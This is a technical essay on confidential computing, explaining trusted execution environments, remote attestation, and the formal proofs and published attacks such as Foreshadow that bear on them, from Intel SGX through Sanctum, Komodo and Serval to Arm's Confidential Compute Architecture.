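# Verified trusted execution environments and remote attestation for confidential AI workloads

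## Background: protected execution, measurement and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area of a computer. The machine's operating system, hypervisor (the software that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones) and operator should be unable to read or change the contents of this area. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded into the TEE, and a remote party checks that statement before sending anything secret. The industry calls this combination confidential computing. Cloud providers sell it to customers who want to run sensitive work, including AI models and the data people send them, on machines they do not control.

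Protected execution, measurement and remote attestation all depend on firmware and protocols, which contain bugs like other software. Since about 2016, researchers and some manufacturers have tried to rule out whole classes of these bugs with machine-checked mathematical proofs. How useful such a proof is depends on what the vendors promise, which is narrower than the phrase "confidential computing" suggests.

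### Data in use

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, sorts data into three states: at rest on a disk, in transit over a network, and in use by a processor. Disk encryption protects data at rest, and TLS, the internet's standard encryption protocol, protects data in transit. Neither protects data in use, because a program must decrypt the data into memory to process it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by computing on encrypted data, but the Consortium rates its speed as low, and by itself it doesn't ensure that the server performed the right operations.

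A conventional hypervisor can read and write all the memory and registers of a rented virtual machine, so anyone who controls the hypervisor can copy out keys or alter running code. Providers respond with background checks and access audits, but these do not change the architecture, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer from a company that works on confidential computing.

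The Consortium defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside or alter the code. In AMD's design, for example, a small separate processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, so the hypervisor never holds the key. The controller encrypts the virtual machine's private data as it leaves the chip for the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back.

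Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from tampering with a guest's memory. The hypervisor chooses which physical page of memory backs each guest address, so it could swap two pages, or put back an old one, without decrypting anything. That would break the basic rule, stated in *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016), that a read must return the most recent value written. This guarantee is called memory freshness. AMD enforces it against a malicious hypervisor with a table of page ownership that the processor checks on memory accesses. The table does not stop attackers with physical access to the memory hardware, and several of the attacks of 2025 and 2026 used such access.

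### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

An enclave is a TEE that protects one program or part of a program. The standard example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015. Costan and Devadas describe a hypothetical service that processes medical images. The code that decrypts and analyses the images runs inside the enclave, while the code that receives and stores the encrypted uploads stays outside. This keeps the trusted computing base small, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. However, programmers have to split their applications in two, and doing this badly can leak secrets. Memory was also limited, with all the enclaves on an early SGX machine sharing about 128 MB, according to Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*.

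A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) protects a whole virtual machine from its hypervisor and runs existing applications unmodified. AMD introduced the approach with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), and the current version, SEV-SNP, adds page-ownership checks. Intel's counterpart is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and Arm's is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), whose firmware Arm designed with formal proof in mind. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, attributes the shift towards confidential VMs to SGX's performance problems, programming restrictions and lack of support for GPUs, which run most AI.

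This convenience enlarges the trusted computing base, which now includes an entire guest operating system. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that Linux developers traditionally worried about malicious user programs and a limited set of external attackers. Inside a confidential VM, however, the devices and interrupts the kernel handles may come from the adversary.

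### What the vendors leave out

A threat model is the set of powers that a designer assumes an attacker has. The threat model for TEEs includes broad control over software, so the attacker may run the hypervisor, rewrite its page tables, and pause the guest at any time, but it excludes some other powers.

Availability is the simplest exclusion. Whoever controls the machine can switch it off, and no vendor claims otherwise.

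Side channels are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing, power use or effect on shared caches. The Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that processes a secret number bit by bit, doubling for each 0 and doubling then adding for each 1. An attacker who can tell an addition from a doubling in the power trace can read the secret without seeing the protected memory. The programmer can close this leak by adding a dummy addition for each 0. But TDX, SEV and CCA all place architectural side channels in general out of scope, according to a comparison by Bertani et al. in *Confidential Computing*.

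Published threat models differ on which physical attacks they cover. The Consortium includes "basic" attacks, such as monitoring the memory bus and extracting the contents of chilled memory chips, but excludes long or invasive work on the processor. AMD's threat model, as Asad and colleagues describe it, excludes tampering on the memory bus. Bertani et al. list the chilled-memory attack as covered by TDX, not covered by SEV, and dependent on the implementation for CCA. The label "confidential computing" therefore does not guarantee any particular protection against someone with physical access to the machine.

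This matters because the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the machine room too, so an SEV-SNP customer has to trust the company with the machine room while distrusting it with the hypervisor. ANSSI concludes that the technology is not strong enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks, and tells customers who distrust their provider to find another or use their own hardware. It still recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence, which seems right for customers mainly worried about a careless provider or a neighbouring tenant.

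### Remote attestation, step by step

The common vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. One of their use cases is a server that holds a machine-learning model and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass. The verifier and the relying party can be the same machine. The sequence runs roughly like this:

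1. Everything starts from a root of trust, a component that nothing beneath it can measure. The verifier has to take it on the manufacturer's word. On an AMD server it is the separate security processor, together with secrets that AMD fuses into the chip at the factory.
2. As the machine boots, each layer hashes the next one before starting it: permanent memory hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the kernel. The recorded hash is a measurement. A layer must have no way to rewrite its own measurement afterwards, or the exercise is pointless.
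3. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once. The attester must include it in the signed evidence, so a recording of an old exchange will fail. This gives evidence freshness of a limited kind: the signature is recent, but the measurements under it may date from boot.
4. The hardware or firmware assembles an attestation report and signs it with the platform's secret attestation key. AMD's report takes up about a kilobyte. It holds the launch measurement, firmware versions, policy settings such as whether debugging is allowed, and 64 bytes that the guest may choose freely.
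5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key to the manufacturer. At AMD a root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip at each firmware version. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root certificate, because anyone able to tamper with a download could substitute a false one. It should also check whether AMD has revoked any of the others.
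6. The verifier compares the reported measurement with a reference value, the known-good hash. To compute that value in advance, someone has to rebuild the software byte for byte. A single timestamp in a binary spoils the match.
7. The relying party decides whether to send its data, release a key or refuse.

A valid report shows that a sound TEE exists somewhere, but not that the client's connection leads to it. To fix this, the guest usually creates a TLS key inside the protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the report's 64 free bytes. Costan and Devadas describe the same idea for SGX, where the signature covers the key-exchange messages along with the measurement.

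### A small example

Suppose a clinic wants a cloud VM to analyse patient scans. To keep the numbers small, let the VM's starting image consist of three pages of memory. SEV-SNP builds its measurement as a chain. Leaving out the page types and permissions that the real calculation also includes, with H for the hash function SHA-384 and D₀ for a fixed starting value:

D₁ = H(D₀, H(page 1), address 1)

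D₂ = H(D₁, H(page 2), address 2)

D₃ = H(D₂, H(page 3), address 3)

The clinic builds the image on its own computer and stores D₃ as the reference value. If the cloud host alters one byte of page 2 to let itself log in, H(page 2) changes, which changes D₂ and then D₃. The host has no practical way to choose a page 3 that restores the original D₃. Loading the right pages in the wrong order or at the wrong addresses also changes D₃.

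The clinic then sends a nonce. The guest makes a TLS key pair, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and requests a report containing that hash. The clinic checks the certificates, the signature, the firmware version, the debug setting, the hash and D₃. If everything matches, it has learned the following:

- A genuine AMD chip with acceptable firmware signed the report after the clinic chose its nonce.
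- The VM started from exactly the bytes the clinic expected, with debugging off.
- The code in that VM committed to this TLS key, so the connection ends there as long as the code keeps the private half to itself.

It has not learned several things it might care about more:

- Whether the code is any good. An image with a back door has the same measurement every time, and a verifier that has approved it will go on approving it.
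- What happened after launch. Someone who breaks into the VM an hour later leaves D₃ unchanged.
- What the VM loaded from disk or the network once it was running. An AI model's weights often arrive this way, and they escape the launch measurement unless code that the clinic has already measured checks them first.
- Whether the host is watching through a side channel, or whether somebody has stolen the secrets behind the chip's attestation key, which researchers have managed on early SEV-SNP processors.

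The main limit of a measurement, as Asad and colleagues note, is that it identifies software without showing how that software behaves. In practice, even the identification can be incomplete, because cloud providers often supply the VM's boot firmware themselves and do not publish it for review. In October 2025, ANSSI knew of no cloud offering for confidential VMs that let a customer audit the full boot chain.

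### Kinds of proof

Attestation only identifies code, so other evidence is needed to show that the code deserves trust. Testing helps, but unlike a proof, it doesn't cover every input. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) gives this limitation as the main reason for proofs about TEEs, after reviewing work with simulation and static analysis that produced no formal guarantee.

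The most familiar property is functional correctness, which means that the code does exactly what its specification says. Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017) proved it in *Komodo* for a small piece of privileged software that provides enclaves on an Arm processor. Their specification relates the machine's state before each call to its state afterward, and includes an abstract table of which enclave owns each memory page. The proof shows that the assembly code never ends in a state that the specification forbids.

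The code stores the table as bits at particular addresses, not in the abstract form. Refinement is a proof that the abstract model allows every behaviour of the code. It lets researchers prove security once on a small, readable model and then apply the result to the code. A specification that leaves choices open needs care, because the code could make a permitted choice depend on a secret.

Correct code can also leak secrets if its specification allows it. To rule this out, researchers prove noninterference, which means that changing secret data never changes what an attacker can observe. The idea goes back to Goguen and Meseguer. In Zhang's version, from *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (2010), if the actions that the observer should not notice are deleted from any sequence of actions, the observer's final view must stay the same.

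Checking every possible sequence directly is hopeless. A theorem published by Rushby in 1992, which *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017) calls the standard route, reduces the task to single steps. Write s ≈ t when the states s and t look the same to the observer. The main condition is that for all such states and every action a:

s ≈ t ⟹ step(s, a) ≈ step(t, a)

Under this condition, two states that look the same to an observer still do after any step. The proof also requires that states related by ≈ give the observer the same output, and that an action the policy hides from the observer leave the state looking the same to that observer, so s ≈ step(s, a). Induction then extends the result from one step to runs of any length. Zhang shows that every secure deterministic system with an unconditional policy has a relation ≈ that meets these conditions, so the method is complete for such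 systems.

An operating system might call the firmware to find out how many pages of memory are free. Before the call, two states that differ only in how much memory an enclave has used look identical from outside the enclave. After the call, the operating system holds the number 40 in one state and 41 in the other. The condition therefore fails, and the proof attempt exposes a leak even though no secret data was transferred.

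Ferraiuolo and colleagues apply the formula twice, with a different observer each time. For confidentiality, the observer is an operating system colluding with a malicious enclave. For integrity, the observer is the honest enclave, so the theorem means that nothing outside the enclave can influence what happens inside it.

Strict noninterference would make an enclave useless because it could never return an answer. The proof therefore includes declassification, an explicitly permitted release of secret data. Komodo's operating system may learn an enclave's return value, the kind of interrupt or error that stopped it, and which spare pages it took or gave back. Four axioms allow these releases, each only at specified moments. It helps to check a noninterference theorem's list of permitted releases early, because anything on it can leak without violating the theorem.

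### Searching protocols for attacks

Attestation is an exchange of messages, and it can fail even when every participant's code is correct. Symbolic protocol analysis looks for such failures. The analyst writes messages as algebraic terms, such as sign((nonce, measurement), key), and assumes a Dolev-Yao attacker, which controls the whole network and can intercept, replay, reorder and recombine anything it has seen. The analysis also assumes perfect cryptography, so the attacker can open an encrypted term if it holds the key but otherwise learns nothing from it, and it cannot forge a signature.

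A tool such as ProVerif or Tamarin then searches for a sequence of messages that breaks a stated goal, such as the requirement that the verifier accept a report only if the attester produced it for this session. If the protocol omits the nonce, the tool should return the replay attack as a concrete trace. If no attack exists, the tool may prove this for any number of sessions at once, but it may also never finish.

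Researchers have used both tools to analyze attestation. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025) cites a ProVerif analysis of one of Intel TDX's security-critical processes and a Tamarin analysis of an anonymous attestation scheme for the TPM, a standard security chip. The paper's own proof complements these analyses because it does not assume perfect cryptography. It uses 2,356 lines of machine-checked reasoning to reduce the security of an attestation protocol to the difficulty of forging the underlying signature.

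### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof in this field depends on a model, a threat model and a trusted computing base. The Komodo paper states its own unusually clearly. Its trusted computing base includes the verification tools Dafny and Z3, the assembler, the linker, the bootloader and the processor. Its model of the Arm processor leaves out caches, so its theorems cannot rule out cache attacks, and the paper declares side channels out of scope. The paper also does not try to show that a program inside an enclave uses Komodo sensibly, so an enclave can still write its own secrets to shared memory.

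A model can also be wrong. VRASED, a design for remote attestation on small embedded devices, has verified hardware and software. *Cerisier* (2026), which presents a method for proving things about programs that rely on attestation, reports that Bognar and colleagues later found various errors in how VRASED was verified.

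## 2016 to 2020: the first machine-checked proofs about enclaves

Intel implements SGX's enclave instructions inside the processor, largely in microcode, the internal program that carries out a processor's more complicated instructions. Outsiders cannot inspect this code. The instruction that adds a page to an enclave, for example, has to check that the page is free and that the enclave is in the right state, update the records for both, and guard against conflicting changes from other processor cores. Ferraiuolo and colleagues judged the whole mechanism to be close in complexity to an operating-system microkernel. Intel had verified some models of SGX, but the researchers saw no formal connection between those models and the shipped implementation, in which Intel had already patched at least one vulnerability.

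Improvements to SGX also came slowly. In October 2014 Intel specified a second version, which lets an enclave add and release memory while it runs. Three years later, Intel had not announced a processor that supported it.

Two groups proposed nearly the same remedy. The hardware would still do what only hardware can, such as isolating or encrypting memory. A small program called a security monitor, running with more privilege than the operating system, would take over the bookkeeping. People could then read the monitor, update it without replacing the chip, and perhaps prove it correct.

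### Sanctum: partitioning the cache

In *Sanctum*, Costan, Lebedev and Devadas (2016) designed such a monitor for a modified processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. They saw little hope of verifying existing system software, because the seL4 kernel had taken 20 person-years to verify with only 9,000 lines of code, while the Xen hypervisor had 150,000 and Linux over 17 million. Their monitor had fewer than 5,000 lines of C++. It could stay small because the operating system still allocates memory and cores to enclaves, and the monitor only checks each allocation and writes it into the hardware's configuration registers.

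Most of Sanctum's hardware changes deal with leaks that SGX's threat model leaves out. Processor cores share a large cache divided into sets, and certain bits of an address determine which set can hold the data. An attacker can fill a set with its own data, let the enclave run, and then time how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means that something, probably the enclave, used an address that maps to the same set and pushed the attacker's data out. Repeating this many times can expose a cryptographic key.

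Costan and colleagues explain their fix with a toy computer that has 4,096-byte pages and a cache of 512 sets with 64-byte lines. Bits 0 to 5 of an address select the byte within a line, and bits 6 to 14 select the set. Bits 0 to 11 give the position within a page, and the higher bits form the page number, which privileged software controls. Bits 12 to 14 therefore belong to the page number and also help select the set. They divide memory into eight regions, and data from different regions never share a set. Once the monitor gives each region to a single owner, the attacker and the enclave have no sets in common.

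On an ordinary machine, each region would consist of every eighth page, which is awkward for fast devices, since they need large contiguous buffers. Sanctum adds a small circuit that rotates the bits of the page number before they reach the cache. In the toy machine, which has 256 KB of memory, rotating by three bits makes each region one contiguous 32 KB block.

Page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones, also leak information because the processor marks in them which pages the program has touched. SGX leaves an enclave's tables where the operating system can read these marks. Sanctum keeps the tables in the enclave's own memory, and an added circuit checks every entry the processor fetches. The monitor flushes each core's smaller, private caches on every switch into or out of an enclave. The cache partitioning added a few percent to running time in simulation,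 and the processor's clock speed stayed the same.

A replaceable monitor helps a remote party only if that party can find out which monitor is running. In Sanctum, a routine in permanent memory hashes the monitor at boot and certifies an attestation key for that monitor. It then blocks access to the processor's secrets until the next reset, so a malicious monitor cannot obtain a certificate with another monitor's hash. The monitor passes the key to a dedicated signing enclave, because the timing of signatures computed in the monitor itself might reveal the key. The signing enclave has the same cache protection as any other enclave.

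Costan and colleagues argued in prose that this design was secure, but did not check the argument by machine. They left out attacks that exploit contention for memory bandwidth. They also assumed correct hardware, so their claims did not cover attacks that exploit hardware bugs.

### Komodo: a proof down to the assembly code

Komodo, published the following year, has a machine-checked proof. It runs on Arm processors with TrustZone, which splits the machine into a normal world for the operating system and a secure world for trusted code. In the secure world, Komodo's monitor runs in the privileged modes and enclaves run in the unprivileged mode. Besides this separation, the design needs isolated memory, a root of trust for attestation and a source of random numbers.

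The operating system can make 12 different calls to the monitor, and an enclave can make seven. To build an enclave, the operating system picks free pages and asks the monitor to assign each one a role, such as holding data, a page table or a thread's saved registers. The monitor records the type and owner of every page in its table. During construction, it hashes the enclave's initial contents, addresses, permissions and entry points. The enclave can run only after a final call fixes this hash as its measurement.

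Ten of the operating system's 12 calls never run enclave code. The specification treats each as a mathematical function that takes the old table of page owners and the call's arguments, and returns a new table and an error code. The other two calls start or resume an enclave. For these, the specification defines the machine's state when the enclave gains control: which page table the processor uses, what the enclave's pages contain, and what is in each register the enclave can see. The implementation may store its records in any form, as long as this state matches the specification.

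Such a specification is useful even for so little code, because the team's earlier unverified version, with about 650 lines of C and 300 of assembly, contained critical security bugs. One call takes two free pages and starts a new enclave with them. The code checked that both pages were free but not that they were different, so a caller could pass the same page twice. The team noticed this only when they failed to prove that the call kept the table consistent. Another bug let the operating system share the monitor's own memory with an enclave, because the code checked for enclave pages but not for the monitor's pages.

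For the noninterference proof, Ferraiuolo and colleagues had to define when two states look the same to an observer. To an enclave, they look the same under these conditions:

- The same pages are free, and the same pages belong to the enclave.
- The enclave's own pages have identical contents.
- Every other page has the same type in both states. Page tables must match exactly, and threads must agree on whether they have been interrupted, but data and saved registers may differ.

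An operating system working with a malicious enclave can also see shared memory and the registers outside monitor mode, so these must match too. The noninterference theorem requires other enclaves' page tables to match from the start, so it protects an enclave's data and saved registers but does not guarantee that its memory layout stays secret.

This kind of proof must cover the monitor starting an enclave, even though the enclave's code is not known in advance. The proof therefore models the code's effect on each register and page as an unknown function of the state visible to the enclave and a seed that stands for any remaining randomness. It then compares two runs with the same seed. If the monitor presents the enclave with the same visible state in both, the unknown functions must return the same results. The rest of the problem concerns only the monitor, whose code is known.

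Komodo also blocks an attack that works on SGX, in which the operating system removes an enclave's pages from memory and uses the resulting page faults to see which ones the enclave tries to access. The operating system cannot cause these faults in a Komodo enclave, but according to the paper, this is only because Komodo does not yet support moving enclave pages out to disk.

#### What the proof cost and what it missed

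The project took about two person-years, not counting a hashing routine inherited from earlier work. The first version accounted for a year and a half of that, including the time to learn verification tools that were still changing. Ferraiuolo and colleagues count 2,710 lines of implementation and 18,655 lines of proof, about seven lines of proof for each line of code. Another 4,446 lines make up the trusted specification, which includes the model of the Arm processor and the program that prints the final assembly. Readers therefore have to trust more lines than the proof verifies, although a specification should be easier to review than assembly code.

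Adding dynamic memory, which SGX users were still waiting for, took six person-months. Only three person-weeks of that went into updating the noninterference proofs. This is decent evidence that verified software can evolve faster than a processor, at least when the software is a research prototype.

Entering and leaving a Komodo enclave took 738 processor cycles, compared with about 7,100 that other researchers had measured for SGX. The comparison favors Komodo because SGX also encrypts memory, but it suggests that implementing enclaves in software does not inherently make them slower.

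The proof requires the monitor and all enclaves to run on a single processor core, though the operating system may use the others. Concurrent low-level code was hard to verify, and Arm's loose rules about the order in which cores see each other's writes made it harder. The team suggested putting one lock around the whole monitor, so that only one core could run it at a time and the existing style of proof would still apply, but they had not implemented this.

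Komodo's prototype wasn't secure in practice either, because it ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, a hobby computer that cannot isolate the secure world's memory or produce hardware-backed attestations. Komodo had verified code for one enclave to attest itself to another on the same machine, but the team had not yet written the enclave needed to turn this into remote attestation.

Running the verified system still exposed bugs, all in trusted or under-specified parts. The assembly printer printed the wrong register in some instructions. Some accesses to control registers lacked the barrier instructions that force the processor to finish earlier work first. The bootloader, monitor and Linux driver used inconsistent cache settings, so the two worlds could see different contents in the same shared page. None of these bugs contradicts a theorem, but they suggest that the hardware model and the unverified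 tools are where to look for bugs after verification.

The public code repository for Microsoft's Project Komodo is now read-only and unmaintained. Arm's Realm Management Monitor (RMM) continued the idea of a small verified monitor.

### The Trusted Abstract Platform: what a remote user needs

Komodo's theorems concern one monitor, so they don't directly establish what a remote user of any enclave platform can conclude about a program's run from a correct measurement. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) addresses this broader question with a definition that covers both SGX and Sanctum.

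"A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves" (2017) describes an enclave program by its initial memory and its configuration, such as its entry point and address range. At each step the program reads inputs, changes its private state and writes outputs. Inputs include random numbers and any memory outside the enclave, which the attacker can alter at will. The program's meaning is the set of all runs it could produce, one for each possible sequence of inputs. A platform provides secure remote execution if every run of the program on that platform belongs to this set, and if the attacker sees no more of the run than a stated observation function permits.

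Proving this directly would be unwieldy, so Subramanyan and colleagues split it into three properties:

- **Secure measurement.** Two enclaves have the same measurement exactly when they start in the same state, and enclaves that start in the same state and receive the same inputs behave identically.
- **Integrity.** Take two runs of one enclave with the same starting state and the same inputs. Even if the attacker acts differently in each, the enclave's states and outputs match at every step.
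- **Confidentiality.** Take two runs in which the enclaves may hold different secrets, but the attacker takes the same actions and the permitted observations match. The attacker's own state then matches at every step, so it has learned nothing else.

The decomposition theorem states that secure measurement, integrity and confidentiality together imply secure remote execution. Suppose the user sends program e and the machine launches program r, which may not be e. If their measurements differ, the user stops. If they match, secure measurement means that r starts in the same state as e and behaves in the same way. Integrity means that the attacker can influence the run only through its inputs, which the definition already allows, and confidentiality limits what the attacker sees.

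The definition does not guarantee that the program will run at all, or that it will run only once. The attacker may start many copies, so the user has to avoid giving secrets to the extra ones. The definition also does not cover data that the enclave saves to disk, which the attacker could replace with an old version.

The Trusted Abstract Platform (TAP) is an idealised machine that meets the definition. It has memory, a cache, a record of which enclave owns each address, and a few operations such as launch, enter, pause and attest. TAP does not launch an enclave if two of its private virtual addresses point to the same physical address. Without this rule, an attacker could build two enclaves that have the same measurement but behave differently, so a user who checked the measurement would learn little about how the enclave behaves.

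Subramanyan and colleagues proved integrity against all three of the attackers they defined. Confidentiality depends on which attacker the platform faces:

| What the attacker can observe | What the platform must guarantee | Sanctum model | SGX model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory outside the enclave | Nothing further | Proved | Proved |
| Also, whether that memory is in the cache | Enclave memory never shares a cache set with other memory | Proved | Condition fails |
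| Also, the enclave's address mappings and their access marks | Both separate cache sets and private page tables | Proved | Condition fails |

The results for Sanctum and SGX come from refinement. For each platform, the team wrote a model and showed that every operation in it, including the attacker's, corresponds to an operation of TAP or leaves TAP's state unchanged. The second case matters because launching an enclave takes several calls on the real platforms and only one on TAP. Refinement preserves the security properties proved here, which compare two runs that must stay equal, though it does not preserve every security property.

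Sanctum's second row is provable because of its cache regions. The model includes the function from addresses to cache sets, and the proof shows that the monitor's allocation rules keep enclave memory and outside memory in separate sets. SGX shares its last-level cache and exposes its page tables, so the same property cannot be proved for SGX. From the failed condition, a designer can tell which leak remains and what would have to change.

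The models and proofs came to about 9,100 lines, and the tools checked them in under five minutes. This was possible because the models simplify real machines. The SGX model follows Intel's programming manual, assumes that SGX computes measurements correctly, and leaves out memory encryption and the movement of pages to disk. TAP runs one thread on one core, assumes that only software can change memory, and treats hashing and signing as ideal. Subramanyan and colleagues left it to others to show that an actual implementation of Sanctum matches their model of it. *Cerberus* (2022) later extended TAP to let several enclaves share read-only memory, and proved that secure remote execution still holds.

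### Serval: proofs without the manual labour

Projects like Komodo took a lot of work. In their conference slides, Nelson and colleagues put the proof of CertiKOS, another verified system, at 200,000 lines. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues tried to remove most of this work in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (2019).

With Serval, a developer writes an interpreter for a processor's instruction set, a program that carries out the instructions one by one. Serval then runs the interpreter on symbols instead of numbers. One of the paper's examples is a six-instruction program that computes the sign of a number. The interpreter returns 1 when given 42, but when given an unknown x, it returns an expression that equals −1 if x is negative, 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. An automated solver then looks for any x for which this expression disagrees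 with the specification. The developer gets a concrete failing case if the solver finds one, and the program is correct for every input if the solver can show that none exists.

Branches are the main obstacle. After a test on x, the position of the next instruction is an expression, "instruction 4 if x is negative, otherwise instruction 2", and a naive tool may then consider every instruction in the program. Serval splits such expressions into separate concrete cases. It offers several optimisations of this kind, and a profiler helps developers find where they need them. Every loop must have a fixed bound, or the evaluation never ends, and this requirement rules out a lot of software. Security monitors fit it well because each call does a limited amount of work.

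Nelson and colleagues ported Komodo and CertiKOS to a RISC-V board and proved functional correctness and noninterference again, this time automatically. They had to change the interfaces and code of both systems to make the automation work, but they could write the monitors in ordinary C and assembly and verify the binary produced by a standard compiler. Verifying the binary would expose a compiler mistake, whereas a proof about C source code applies to the binary only if the compiler is trusted or separately verified.

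They also applied Serval to Keystone, an open-source framework for enclaves on RISC-V, and to compilers inside the Linux kernel that translate small programs into machine code. They found 18 new bugs across the two projects, and the developers confirmed and fixed all of them. I would not use that number to judge Keystone's quality, because it covers both projects, but it does show that the method is useful on code written without Serval in mind. The proofs took less work with Serval, but the ported monitors still came with no guarantees about concurrency or side channels, which Komodo had also left out.

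### Foreshadow: an attack below the model

By then an attack had shown how much could go wrong in those areas. To save time, a modern processor often executes instructions before it has determined whether they should run, and discards their results if they should not have. This is called transient execution. The discarded instructions can still leave traces in the cache. In August 2018 Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, in *Foreshadow*, exploited a bug in how Intel processors did this to read the secrets of SGX enclaves in plain text.

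The attack targets the first-level cache, where an enclave's data sits unencrypted while the processor works on it. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker arranges for the page tables to mark the enclave's page as absent, then tries to read a byte from it.
2. The read must fail. Before the processor reports the failure, however, it passes the cached byte to the instructions that follow.
3. Those instructions use the byte's value to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory, and load from there.
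4. The processor discards all of this work, but the chosen place remains in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. The fast one gives the value of the byte.

An attacker can succeed even if the enclave's code contains no mistakes, and does not always need to control the operating system's kernel. Piessens, Silberstein and colleagues, from the same team, describe a wider problem in which one virtual machine could read physical memory belonging to another, or to the hypervisor.

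The Foreshadow researchers extracted full cryptographic keys from enclaves that Intel supplied, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can sign a valid report for an enclave that does not exist. To protect privacy, SGX reports do not identify the machine that signed them, so a verifier could not simply reject the compromised machine. Decipher's *What IT Needs to Know About Foreshadow* quotes the researchers as saying that a single compromised machine was enough "to erode trust in the entire SGX ecosystem".

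No theorem about SGX turned out to be false. In TAP, a program that tries to load from memory it does not own gets only a failure. The model's cache records which addresses it holds but not the data stored there, so an attacker who observes the cache can learn at most which addresses an enclave has accessed. Subramanyan and colleagues had already reported that SGX leaks this information. Foreshadow revealed the contents of enclave memory, because a forbidden load could briefly succeed on Intel's real processors. The model gave attackers no way to obtain those contents. The definition of secure remote execution also assumes that nobody can forge an attestation, which is no longer true once the signing key is exposed.

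Van Bulck and colleagues blamed a bug in Intel's implementation and defended the architecture of SGX and of TEEs in general. That seems right, because another processor could implement the same instructions without the flaw. But it was less reassuring for customers, who have to run their programs on an actual chip and cannot tell from the architecture whether that chip behaves as described.

Sanctum's monitor already flushed each core's private caches when an enclave stopped running, to defend against timing attacks, and this would probably have removed the data that Foreshadow reads. A software monitor can add such a defence later if the hardware offers a way to flush. But a proof about the monitor cannot establish that flushing is enough unless its model of the processor includes transient execution. In 2025 and 2026, attacks by researchers with physical access to the machines challenged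 TAP's assumption that only software can change memory.

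## 2021 to 2024: Arm designs its confidential computing firmware to be proved

In 2021, Arm announced CCA, its architecture for confidential VMs, which it calls Realms. As in Sanctum and Komodo, the hardware does a few simple things and a small program does the rest. Arm worked with researchers at Columbia University to prove that program correct before any chip with the new features existed.

*Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the alternatives that Arm rejected. Arm could have changed what existing instructions do inside a protected VM. Debug registers, for instance, are designed to let a hypervisor inspect its guests. But the instruction set had grown over several decades, and it was hard to tell what such changes would break. Arm could also have added a hardware table that records the owner of every page, which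 is close to AMD's approach. Such a table needs a lot of information for each page, which would slow address translation. Managing it would take either privileged software or complex new instructions, and the instructions would almost certainly need microcode, which Arm's architecture did not use.

### Four worlds and one table

CCA's hardware assigns each 4 KB page of physical memory to one of four worlds. Ordinary operating systems and hypervisors run in the Non-secure world. The Secure world, which Arm processors already had under the name TrustZone, holds the manufacturer's security services. Realms run in the new Realm world. The Root world, also new, holds the firmware that switches a processor between the other three.

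A granule protection table records which world each page belongs to ("granule" is Arm's word for a page of physical memory). The hardware checks this table on every memory access, including accesses by devices, and applies fixed rules:

| Software running in | Non-secure pages | Secure pages | Realm pages | Root pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-secure world | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
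| Secure world | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Realm world | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Root world | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The granule protection table does not record which Realm owns a page, so this hardware table alone cannot isolate Realms from each other. Isolation also depends on two pieces of firmware. The EL3 monitor runs in the Root world at the processor's highest privilege level, and only it can change the granule protection table. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) runs in the Realm world with more privilege than the Realms. It keeps its own record of what each page is for and controls the Realms' page tables.

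The RMM can be small because the hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time and emulates devices. The prototype had 3,200 lines of C and 300 of assembly, and the parts of the EL3 monitor that matter at run time added 100 lines of C and 700 of assembly.

A single page passes through these steps on its way into a Realm and back:

1. The hypervisor picks a free page and asks the RMM to take it. The request goes through the EL3 monitor, which switches the processor into the Realm world.
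2. The RMM looks in its own record to make sure that the hypervisor has not already handed over this page. It then asks the EL3 monitor to move the page. The monitor checks that the page is currently Non-secure and changes its entry in the granule protection table. From this moment the hardware blocks the hypervisor from reading or writing the page.
3. The hypervisor asks the RMM to use the page for a Realm's data at a particular Realm address. If the Realm has not started yet, the RMM can copy in contents from a Non-secure page, and it adds a hash of the contents and the address to the Realm's measurement. Once the Realm is active the measurement is fixed, and the hypervisor can add pages only at unused addresses and without choosing their contents.
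4. The RMM enters the page in the Realm's page table, and the Realm can use it.
5. The hypervisor may demand the page back at any time, without the Realm's permission. The RMM removes it from the page table, fills it with zeros and asks the EL3 monitor to make it Non-secure again. If the Realm then touches the missing address, the access fails and the Realm cannot continue.

At each step the firmware either makes one small change or returns an error. If a missing check let the RMM put one Realm's page into another Realm's page table, every hardware check would still pass, because both Realms belong to the same world. The customer's guarantees therefore depend on a few thousand lines of firmware, which makes that code a good target for a proof.

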